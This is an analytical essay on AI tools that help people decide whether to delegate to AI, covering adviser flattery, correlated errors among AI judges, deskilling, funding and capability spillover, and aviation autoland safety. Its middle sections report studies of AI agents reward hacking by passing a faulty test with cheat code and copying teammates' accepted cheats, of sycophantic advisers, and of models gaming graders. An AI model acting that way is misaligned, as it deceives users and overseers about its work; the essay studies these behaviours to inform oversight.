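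Flattery does less damage to people who expect it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows this with a simple model of two users with opposite starting beliefs and an adviser that shades its answer toward each of them. In the model, users who correctly allow for flattery are not misled on average, and those who underestimate it converge less than they should. Suppose two board members put the chance that a system is unfit at 2% and 10%. An honest adviser would tell both of them 6%, but one that moves halfway toward each user's view tells the first 4% and the second 8%. If both know that it moves halfway, they can work back to 6%. If they take the answers at face value, they still disagree, and the first member delegates because, with the usual stakes, any chance below 4.8% is acceptable.

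### Trust lock-in and unequal tools

People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that everyone uses. This feedback loop is usually harmless, but it can lead to trust lock-in. Users can also ask an AI adviser which adviser to use, which they can't do with a popular encyclopedia. Its maker has a commercial reason to have it praise itself and criticize its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also build an apparently neutral tool and wait for people to depend on it.

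Forethought doubts that the risk of lock-in is an argument against building epistemic tools early, because some tool will come first anyway. If the people who worry about lock-in stay out, someone less careful will get the advantage. That seems right, but it also gives early builders a duty to make their tools easy to leave, for example by letting users run all their past questions through a rival tool.

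Some parties may also have much better tools than others. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power can use that power to build better tools, so whoever has the most money may own the best ones. The owner can use better information to win in markets or politics, then use those gains to stay ahead. When the decision is whether to delegate to AI, the AI company may well have the best tools. Its regulator would then have to judge the company's system with a worse tool or borrow the company's own. Borrowing it would be circular, because the regulator would be relying on the company's AI to judge the company's AI.

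### Loss of skill

A president who never reads a raw report may eventually be unable to tell a good briefing from a bad one. Medicine has the clearest measurements of this kind of loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

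The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients might explain part of the fall. A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and showed no significant loss or lasting gain afterward.

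The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall to about 23%. They also got no measurable help from the AI while they had it, and people may lose a skill only if they rely on the tool. So skill loss is a real possibility, but the evidence for its size is weak. A hospital can track how many growths its doctors find, but a board has no similar measure of whether it is getting worse at judging AI systems.

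### Why a second opinion adds little

One remedy is to ask several AIs, which helps to the extent that they miss different faults. Consider three advisers that each miss a fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or once in 1,000, which is a hundred times less often than a single adviser. If the advisers are identical, all three miss it once in 10, so the two extra advisers add nothing.

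For two advisers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent advisers both fail 0.5% of the time, and two whose errors overlap completely fail together 5% of the time.

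People often try to lower ρ by picking models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that this helped a little. With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, ρ was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. For two advisers that each err 10% of the time, that difference lowers the chance of a joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The measured rate of joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method and rose slightly with another. Choosing a more accurate second adviser usually helps more than choosing a more unusual one.

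Adding more advisers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

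All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single judge on this test (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two others. If the three advisers from the start of this calculation made errors as correlated as those judges' errors, then under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial, in which some faults are harder for everyone) all three would miss a fault about once in 37 cases. By comparison, a single adviser would miss it once in 10 cases, and three independent advisers would all miss it once in 1,000.

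The judges in that study are old models, and "correct" meant agreeing with most of 100 people. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which model to believe. More accurate models won't necessarily make a panel more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors.

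AI models also tend to make the same errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably overstates the problem, because even perfect forecasters would all miss together when something unlikely happens. But all the models did, on average, give events too high a probability. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' shared errors had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

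Mixed panels of AI judges did better than uniform ones in the debate experiments described earlier, so mixing them still makes sense, but it doesn't justify multiplying their error rates together.

### Advisers that see each other's work

Advisers can also become correlated once they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. Agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy a test, and were supposed to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest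 work.

The cheat was only part of the cause, since just telling lone agents that code passing the tests would be accepted raised cheating to 44%. Rejecting cheats also gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved just 1 cheat in 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked fairly well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

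All the tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The reviewer's near-perfect score is also encouraging for AI oversight. But the agents that copied the cheat were doing the work rather than reviewing it, and an adviser asked to test a system is doing work too. If three AIs examine a new model and each can read the reports the board has already accepted, one shortcut could end up in all three reports. A board can avoid this with little effort by keeping the advisers apart until each has reported, and by circulating any objection before it accepts any report.

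### Replies that depend on scoring

A public track record lets the president judge a forecaster's accuracy without taking its word for it, because anyone can compare its forecasts with what happened. Forethought therefore worries less about epistemic misalignment in forecasting than in conceptual research. A track record also reduces the risk of flattery and lock-in, since a forecaster that tells people what they want to hear will score badly, and a newcomer can win users by scoring better.

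Checking an AI adviser's track record works only where its answers can be scored in time to inform the decision. A forecast for 2060 can't be. People also can't safely assume that a good record on scored questions carries over to other questions, because a model that had learned to produce whatever its grader rates highly would do best on questions it predicted would be graded. People also need questions with known answers to choose the most accurate second adviser or to measure how often two advisers are wrong on the same question.

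Philosophers are divided in the same way about when to defer to AI. Preemptionists argue that a reliable authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, because if the AI is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's judgment will on average lead to more errors. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, objects that an AI may have overlooked something the user knows, and that its success makes people assume it hasn't. Users who drop their own reasons are also left with none if the AI gives only a verdict.

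Lange prefers to treat the AI's output as one reason among others. Users defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The experiments on human-AI teams partly support preemptionism for questions whose answers can be scored. People who were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews would have done better to follow the AI every time. When nobody can score the answers, the track-record argument doesn't apply, and Lange's view is clearly the better guide. The first situation on the list is enough reason for the president not to simply defer to the AI about cyber defenses, unless someone has shown that it is reliable on such questions.

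But the list protects users less than it appears to. Advisers with correlated errors will seldom disagree on the questions they all get wrong, and users who have lost their skills will rarely have evidence of their own. Lange argues that weighing the AI's output against other reasons keeps people in practice. That is true if they keep doing it, but someone who has found nothing wrong for a year may well stop looking.

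### Checks that need no score

Auditable tools help even when nobody knows the right answer. An auditor can read an AI adviser's instructions, see which sources it used, and check whether it recommends its maker's products more often than other advisers do. To test for flattery, the auditor can pose first as a user who favors delegation and then as one who opposes it, asking the same question each time. If the two risk estimates differ, at least one is wrong, whatever the true risk is.

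Gorbett and colleagues use a similar method to catch errors that two models share. They take two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask about each separately. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. Depending on the test, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The method misses errors where a model consistently picks the false statement, and if developers trained models for consistency, most of the remaining errors would be of that kind.

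It also matters who builds the tools. An organization that doesn't profit from engagement or from selling AI has less reason to flatter users or suppress warnings. Such organizations rarely have much money, so Forethought suggests they might publicly evaluate larger companies' tools, which costs less than building competing ones. Good incentives don't solve epistemic misalignment, however, because an honest builder who can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one can also be misled. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of a solution.

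The president could also keep a small staff to write a random sample of the briefings without AI, perhaps two a week, and compare them with the AI's versions. This would preserve some skill and provide an independent check on what the AI leaves out. If about 100 comparisons over a year found no serious omissions, then by the 3/n rule, probably fewer than 3% of the AI's briefings have one. The estimate covers only omissions the staff would recognize, so they would need their own sources and the skill to use them.

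## Whether early funding speeds up the tools, dangerous capabilities or both

Organizations that don't profit from selling AI may build the most trustworthy tools, but they have little money and little room for mistakes. In the earlier model, early funding is worthwhile only if *a* × *u* × *V* > *k*. The experiments on AI advice gave a rough range for *u*, the chance that a finished tool governs the decision. The remaining unknowns are *a*, the chance that a tool is ready in time only because of the funding, and *k*, the expected harm if the same work also speeds up dangerous AI.

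### What the money can buy

A funder who wants a tool sooner can pay for data, scaffolding, computing power or adoption. The evidence is strongest for data, at least in forecasting.

A language model learns nothing after its training ends, so it can practice forecasting on past events it has never read about, and its trainers don't have to wait months for each event to resolve. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, this way on 5,120 questions. For each question, the model read only news from before a cutoff date and made four forecasts. A separate model then looked up the outcome in later news. Each forecast's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and training made forecasts with above-average rewards more likely.

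For example, suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.81. Training then strengthens the reasoning behind the last two forecasts, especially the 80% one, and weakens the reasoning behind the first two.

Training on a few thousand good questions lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus. It also halved the model's calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. (If a forecaster is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) An untrained model from the same family, seven times larger, scored 0.211, which is worse than the trained model.

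The questions are also cheap to create. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 candidate questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and kept the best 52,000. The dataset, including the test questions, cost about $3,000. Discarding bad questions took the most skill. Over 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer, and training on the unfiltered set made the model a worse forecaster.

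Computing power cost more than data in that project. The final training run took about 1,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and all the experiments together took about 20,000. As AI agents improve, they can run more of these experiments if they have access to enough chips. Forethought therefore suggests persuading AI companies, governments and large charities now that epistemic tools deserve a share of computing power. Forethought's earlier essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) recommends starting such projects inside AI companies, because outsiders may be unable to compete once the companies keep much stronger models to themselves.

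Spending on adoption raises u as well as a. If a good checker exists but a company needs six months of engineering work to connect it to its payroll software, the board can't use the checker until that work is done.

### A lead of six months

The effect of scaffolding is the easiest to quantify. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized forecasters that start-ups had built around such models. This gap roughly measures the combined benefit of scaffolding and specialized training. At the pace of improvement on ForecastBench in 2025, six months of progress improves the Brier score by about 0.008.

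A small gap in Brier scores can reflect errors large enough to reverse a decision. Here, if the better forecaster got every probability exactly right, the other forecaster's probabilities would typically be off by about 9 percentage points (0.09² ≈ 0.008).

On the earlier assumption that a tool is equally likely to arrive at any time in a two-year window, a six-month speed-up has a 25% chance of putting it ahead of the dangerous capability, twice the chance for three months. But the start-ups have already provided those six months, so a new funder can only count the time its own money adds. If that is one month, a is only 1/24, or about 4%.

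The start-ups could also fund more progress themselves by trading on their forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a trained forecaster on 1,265 questions from the betting site Polymarket and found that it could earn "meaningful profit". Profits in a test on past questions may not carry over to real trading, where prices move against large bets and rivals copy what works. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecaster trained on tens of thousands of news questions still hadn't been tested with real money or in expert tournaments. Even so, the prospect of trading profits gives investors a good reason to pay for accurate forecasts, and Forethought thinks there is probably already enough interest in funding them.

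### Why a head start fades

A funder can also pay for a head start and then lose it when newer models make the work easier. In 2024, Forethought recommended using AI to generate and resolve forecasting questions. Its main worry was that the models available then might not be good enough, and that the next generation would make the job much easier. That worry was reasonable. Sixteen months later, Chandak and colleagues built their dataset for about a few thousand dollars.

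*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, by April 2026, ran the process every day. It collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. An AI agent searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the next evening the system looks up the answers and uses them for training. Someone who paid people to write questions in 2024 would have gained a lead of perhaps a year or two. That lead could have been valuable if an important decision had fallen within that time, but it would be gone by now.

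Better general models cause the same problem. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). Both scores are close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and Opus 4.5 was nearly a year old by then. The training was more useful for saving money, since the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

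AI researchers call one version of this pattern the "bitter lesson", in which methods that rely on more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. A forecasting pipeline with a fixed step for finding base rates will probably be overtaken, because a better model will look for base rates without being told. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. It adds that the market may take a year or two to catch up with a project. Even a tool that lasts only a year can show a government what is coming and give it time to prepare.

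Some work is hard to do later, however cheap AI becomes. If researchers don't record how they decide which experiments to run, nobody can recover those discussions in 2028. Another example is building a model trained only on text written through, say, 2015. Researchers could ask it for five-year forecasts and score them immediately, which might show what kinds of reasoning work over long periods. A developer could produce many such models by training on text in chronological order and saving a copy at each stage. The developer has to commit to this before a large training run begins, and Forethought would want small trials beforehand to see whether the order harms the model. Dating the text is also difficult, because websites often update old articles.

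### Tools that the market neglects

The market supplies forecasts that people can trade on. It seems less likely to supply a good forecast of whether one company's AI agent will hide its mistakes, since few people could bet on the answer and the company may prefer not to know. The same is probably true of outsider-controlled tests with planted faults, five-year forecasts, and help with conceptual questions such as what wisdom would mean for an AI.

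Much of the money for epistemic tools comes from AI companies. Google DeepMind researchers built most of the Habermas Machine, and Anthropic worked with Theorem on the software proofs. Turtel and colleagues work for a company, Lightning Rod Labs, while Chandak and colleagues are mostly at research institutes in Germany. The charity Open Philanthropy paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting, according to Forethought. In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, ran a competition that Goldhaber hoped would produce prototypes of better reasoning systems. None of these organizations is a dependable source of money for someone who wants to tell an AI company's board that its product is unfit.

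Funding can speed up a neglected tool more, but the tool may be so far off that it still arrives after the dangerous capability. Suppose funding would bring a tool forward by a year, and that without funding the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the capability to three years after it. Funding changes which comes first only if the tool would otherwise have arrived in the year after the capability, which is 12 of the 48 months, or 25% of cases. If half of such projects fail, a is 12.5%. That is about three times the 4% for another forecasting start-up, but below the 20% in the earlier example.

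### Whether forecasting practice makes a model smarter

The other side of the inequality, k, depends on capability spillover. Most directly, training a model to forecast might make it better at everything else.

Chandak and colleagues argue that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and revise its picture of the world, and that more training "may lead to emergent improvements" in these abilities. Their trained model became better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a similar result outside forecasting. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made models' confidence less reliable. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this, even on unfamiliar tasks,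 without reducing accuracy.

Better calibration is probably the least worrying kind of spillover. A well-calibrated payroll agent can stop and ask a person when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration may also make an AI agent a somewhat better researcher by reducing wasted attempts, but calibration alone doesn't give it new skills.

Some evidence also suggests that forecasting skill is rather narrow. In a side experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on 20,000 questions each and scored them on open-ended questions with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The untrained model scored −0.009. Training on open-ended questions raised this to 0.086, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions either. If a skill barely carries over from one kind of forecasting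 question to another, it seems unlikely to carry over to designing AI systems.

Larger models may generalize more, so this isn't conclusive. How far gains spread also depends on the type of training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models trained for mathematics. Gains carried over to other tasks much better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, which often lost other abilities. The new forecasting models are also trained by reinforcement learning. However, Turtel and colleagues measured only forecasting, as did Han and colleagues, so their results don't show how far the gains spread.

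### Verifiers as training signals

Copycat developers and rivals worry about verification tools for a different reason. A tool that can distinguish good answers from bad ones can also be used to train a model to give more of the good ones.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, with no reward for solving the problems. Then they tested both copies on solving six sets of problems and on judging solutions that a different model had written.

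| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to check | Correct verdicts after training to solve | Correct verdicts after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to check produced about as much solving ability as training to solve. The largest model also needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Training to solve did little for checking, and it lowered the middle model's checking score below the 59.8% it had without any training. This suggests it would be hard to fund better checkers without also getting better solvers. But the models were small and the subject was mathematics, and Chen and colleagues don't know whether the result holds for larger models or in other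 fields.

A verifier can also determine whether a model gets better or worse when it trains on its own work. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to simple word problems for five rounds, then tested it on the harder problems in MATH-500. When a verifier checked the reasoning behind each solution, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. When the verifier checked only the final answers, the score leveled off at about 47%. Without any check, it fell to 41.4%.

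The gains can spread beyond mathematics. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models that practiced on integrals with a verifier also improved on tests of science, code and general knowledge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a softer verifier, an AI judge that scores technical answers against a list of criteria. Training on its scores raised a small model's results on the graduate-level science test GPQA by 8.7 percentage points, and by 8.1 on the hardest subset. Such judges are especially relevant here because most of the questions a board needs to check have no single right answer that a program could look up.

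Spillover from verifiers therefore looks larger than spillover from forecasting practice. How much a particular grant adds depends on what it funds, since AI companies already train their models with automatic checks on a far larger scale. Funding one more arithmetic checker would change almost nothing, but funding the first reliable judge of research plans might change a great deal.

The time each verdict takes also matters, because training requires huge numbers of them. A check that runs in a second is therefore an excellent training signal. A three-week investigation into whether a payroll agent hides its mistakes is nearly useless for training because it produces only one verdict, though that verdict may be exactly what the board needs.

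### Products that attract investment

Spillover can also happen without any technical discovery. If an AI forecaster makes its owners rich, investors may put more money into AI generally. Forethought considers this possibility for tools peripheral to AI progress, such as automated negotiators. These tools might speed up AI by adding to the hype, but they might also slow it down by drawing talented people away from building more capable models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect on timelines to be very small and, for a well-chosen tool, to matter less than the direct benefits.

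That seems right for most epistemic tools today. Investors already have much stronger reasons to put money into AI than the success of a good AI negotiator. The argument is weaker for a product that is the first to show that AI can do a very profitable kind of work.

### Telling a tool apart from general progress

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to find out whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability. It has three steps:

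1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's score on this combination is its capability score. Among 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results.
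3. Rank the models by capability score and again by the safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If the correlation is high, a developer can raise the safety score by building a bigger model, and may present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary tests averaged 67.5%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. GPQA and the reading test QuALITY, which researchers use to study how people could supervise stronger AI, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%.

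The result most relevant to forecasting tools is that, on a test of general knowledge, models' Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with their accuracy, while their calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Weather forecasts show why. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who can pick out a quarter of the days on which rain is 90% likely, and who correctly says 10% on the others, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, a better score, because they know more about the weather. A funder who pays for lower Brier scores is therefore partly paying for knowledge and reasoning, which general progress also supplies.

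The same calculation would be useful for other epistemic tools. Suppose researchers tested 30 models on finding planted faults in payroll agents. If the correlation between general ability and fault-finding were 90%, the next generation of models would probably find more faults without special funding, so a would be low. There would also be more reason to suspect that work on fault-finding improves general ability. A correlation of 20% would suggest that waiting for better models won't help much, and that a specialized project might.

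But a correlation between models doesn't show that improving one ability improves the other. Taller children know more words because they are older, and teaching them words doesn't make them grow. Turtel and colleagues trained a model to achieve a better Brier score than a model seven times its size, which shows that specialized training can break the usual pattern. Scaffolding can raise a forecaster's score without changing the model. The transfer experiments of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence about spillover because they change a model's training and measure what else changes. Ren and colleagues also used models that are now very old, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation with current ones.

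### Good judgment where data is scarce

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Goldhaber. AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing, and makes up for this by processing data very quickly. It can therefore become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy, where feedback is scarce. Good judgment in those fields may require AI that learns from as little data as people do, but a method for building such AI would also improve its other abilities. Dai asked how anyone could prevent work on good judgment from succeeding before the world is ready for it in other respects, such as alignment.

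Goldhaber agreed that something would have to make up for the lack of data and listed three options. Developers could make AI more data-efficient, the option that worries Dai. They could invest heavily in collecting examples of good reasoning about messy questions, although Goldhaber had no ready example of such a project. Or they could use extensive scaffolding to get better judgment out of models that are strong in some areas and weak in others. Goldhaber thinks systems built from several AI agents carry less risk of directly improving the underlying models.

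The forecasting results partly support this reply. A standard training method noticeably improved a forecaster with only a few thousand questions. But forecasting has plenty of data, since Han and colleagues can collect thousands of new questions every day. There aren't thousands of resolved cases of companies letting an AI design its successor, so the data for that decision would be mostly experts' opinions. Scaffolding can bring out only the judgment a model already has. Goldhaber's answer may be enough for a tool that helps a board avoid obvious mistakes, but it doesn't overcome Dai's objection for AI as wise as Greenblatt thinks full deference requires.

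Forethought is somewhat more hopeful that funding can speed up the tools without also speeding up dangerous capabilities. Its 2024 essay distinguishes understanding the world, as in forecasting, policy and philosophy, from building things, as in coding, AI research and robotics. Building usually offers quicker feedback and more exact mathematics, so the methods that help most with understanding may differ from those that help most with building. Forethought isn't confident about this, and it advises against learning how to train models from scratch on text written by other AI systems, because that would help with both. It would make it easier to build a model with no knowledge of recent decades, but AI companies would also find it very useful.

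Another difficulty with this distinction is that AI research also involves judgment with little feedback, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run. People still make most of these judgments when they use OpenAI's agents, so a method that gave AI better judgment might remove one of the main limits on automated AI research. Ren and colleagues warn that intuitive arguments about which work is separate from general capability are unreliable. They recommend measuring this instead, which isn't possible for a method that nobody has invented yet.

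### Which investments pass the test

Forethought responds to concerns about spillover by weighing each tool that isn't peripheral separately. It compares the benefit of having the tool sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the tool and AI as a whole arrived later as a result. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that people disagree about how harmful faster AI progress is, so no single answer will satisfy everyone. They also expect the case for building tools to grow stronger as AI applications become responsible for more of what happens in the world.

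The benefit could be large. According to Forethought's 2024 essay, its author's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. But this is an argument for tools that people believe and act on, and a more capable model doesn't guarantee that they will do either.

The evidence on spillover is thin, but it suggests roughly this order:

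| Investment | Likely spillover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces, staff training and rules for consulting a tool | Very low | The model doesn't change |
| Private tests with planted faults | Low | They produce few verdicts, and developers can't train on them |
| Scaffolding for one kind of decision | Fairly low | Most of it is specific to the task, though others can copy the general parts |
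| Public sets of resolved forecasts | Moderate | Anyone can train on them, but so far mainly calibration carries over |
| Automatic verifiers and AI judges | High | They can provide rewards for training in many fields |
| New training methods, especially for learning from little data | Very high | They could improve almost every later model |

Keeping the tests private makes them harder for outsiders to inspect. But Forethought notes that a good public benchmark tends to speed up progress on whatever it measures, partly because developers can train against it. A test also becomes less informative once developers use it in training, as the Google run with the misplaced penalty showed, so secrecy may be justified here. An independent auditor could still see the test cases.

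To compare the two ends of the table, suppose the chance of the loss of 20 rises by one percentage point for each month sooner that dangerous AI arrives. Each lost month then adds 0.2 to the expected loss. This figure is a guess, but it makes k easier to think about.

One example is a project that helps a company build an existing fault-checker into its release procedure. With a at 0.125 for a neglected tool, u at 0.5 because the company has committed to using it, and V at 0.61, the benefit is about 0.038. The project would fail the test only if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about six days (0.038 / 0.2 = 0.19 months). Connecting a checker to a company's software seems very unlikely to do that.

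Another project might develop a new method that lets AI learn good judgment from a few examples. Under generous assumptions, a and u are both 0.5 and the resulting tool never passes an unfit system, which raises V to 0.81. The benefit is then about 0.20, five times that of the first project. But the method fails the test if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than a month, and a method that removed AI's need for huge amounts of data could easily do so.

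If the tool informed ten decisions and the lost preparation still did harm only once, the limit would rise to ten months. But people would more likely be less prepared for each decision. Even if an AI company would have found the method six months later, the funder has still given everyone, including the least careful developers, up to six months' head start on more dangerous systems.

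## Automatic landing, mitochondrial donation and reactor safety

Nobody has yet made the largest decisions about delegating to AI, so it isn't possible to check whether having good tools early improves them. But people have made comparable decisions about other technologies. British regulators decided whether an autopilot could land airline passengers in fog, and Parliament decided whether doctors could help create babies with DNA from three people. With about 50 nuclear reactors already running, American officials tried to work out how dangerous they were.

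The same five questions apply to each case: what people had to decide, what helped them judge it, whether that help arrived in time, whether it changed the decision, and what was lost because of the delay.

### Landing in fog

When an autopilot lands a plane in thick fog, the pilot can do little about a mistake in the last few seconds. Some engineers thought early on that this risk was worth taking. According to The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*, F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable", though with some risk.

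The British government began setting up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945. An early article about the unit, on the website of a Signals Museum, explains why the unit didn't just give pilots a picture of the runway. A sharp picture needs short radio waves, but only longer waves pass through all kinds of weather, and perhaps no wavelength could do both. The unit therefore worked on landing the plane automatically.

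Roy Easson, a former member of the unit who flew on many of its tests, describes the system in an online account, *The development of Automatic Landing*. A radio beam guided the plane toward the runway but was too inaccurate for the landing itself. During landing, magnetic cables beside the runway kept the plane in line, and a radio altimeter detected height differences of 2 feet, so the autopilot could raise the nose at the right moment. The unit first demonstrated the whole system on July 3, 1950, and by October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. Charnley's *Blind Landing* reports extensive tests in all weathers.

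### One accident in ten million landings

The safety target was no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings. Test flights alone could not have shown that the system met it. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 landings without an accident show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 670, and showing that the system met the target would take 30 million accident-free landings. Trident airliners had made about 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. At that pace, 30 million landings would take about 9,000 years.

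Engineers can instead treat the target as a budget and divide it among the things that might go wrong. For example, they might allow one accident in 40 million landings for each of four causes: a fault in the autopilot, a false radio signal, a landing too far to one side, and a landing that is too hard. These add up to the full budget of one in ten million.

For equipment faults, engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an autopilot has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing during the final moments of a landing, that is 2,000 times its share of the budget. The Trident eventually used three separate channels, so that the system could detect and ignore one that failed. Two of the three would have to fail in the same landing to cause an accident. If failures are independent, the chance is about 3 × (1/20,000)², or 1 in 130 million, which is well within the budget.

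But if just one fault in a hundred disabled two channels at once, the chance would rise to about 1 in 670,000. AI advisers that share their errors pose the same problem, which the Trident's designers dealt with by giving the channels no common elements. The extra caution led to "nuisance disconnects" in early versions, in which the system switched itself off unnecessarily.

Recorded landings are more useful for the other kind of risk, a plane touching down in the wrong place. Measuring where each plane touches down shows how close even the safe landings came to going wrong, which an accident count can't show. Suppose touchdowns scatter around the center line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 meters, and a plane is in danger if it lands more than 17 meters off. About 1 landing in 70 million would be that far off, compared with 1 in 47,000 if the standard deviation were 4 meters.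 A hundred recorded landings would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.

The calculation is accurate only if errors follow the bell curve, and a rare gust or a distorted radio signal might make extreme errors more common than the curve predicts. Regulators still accept a mixture of analysis and measurement. Under the rules of EASA, the European aviation safety agency, automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing. An airline can't justify a system that is a hundred times riskier by using it for only one landing in a hundred.

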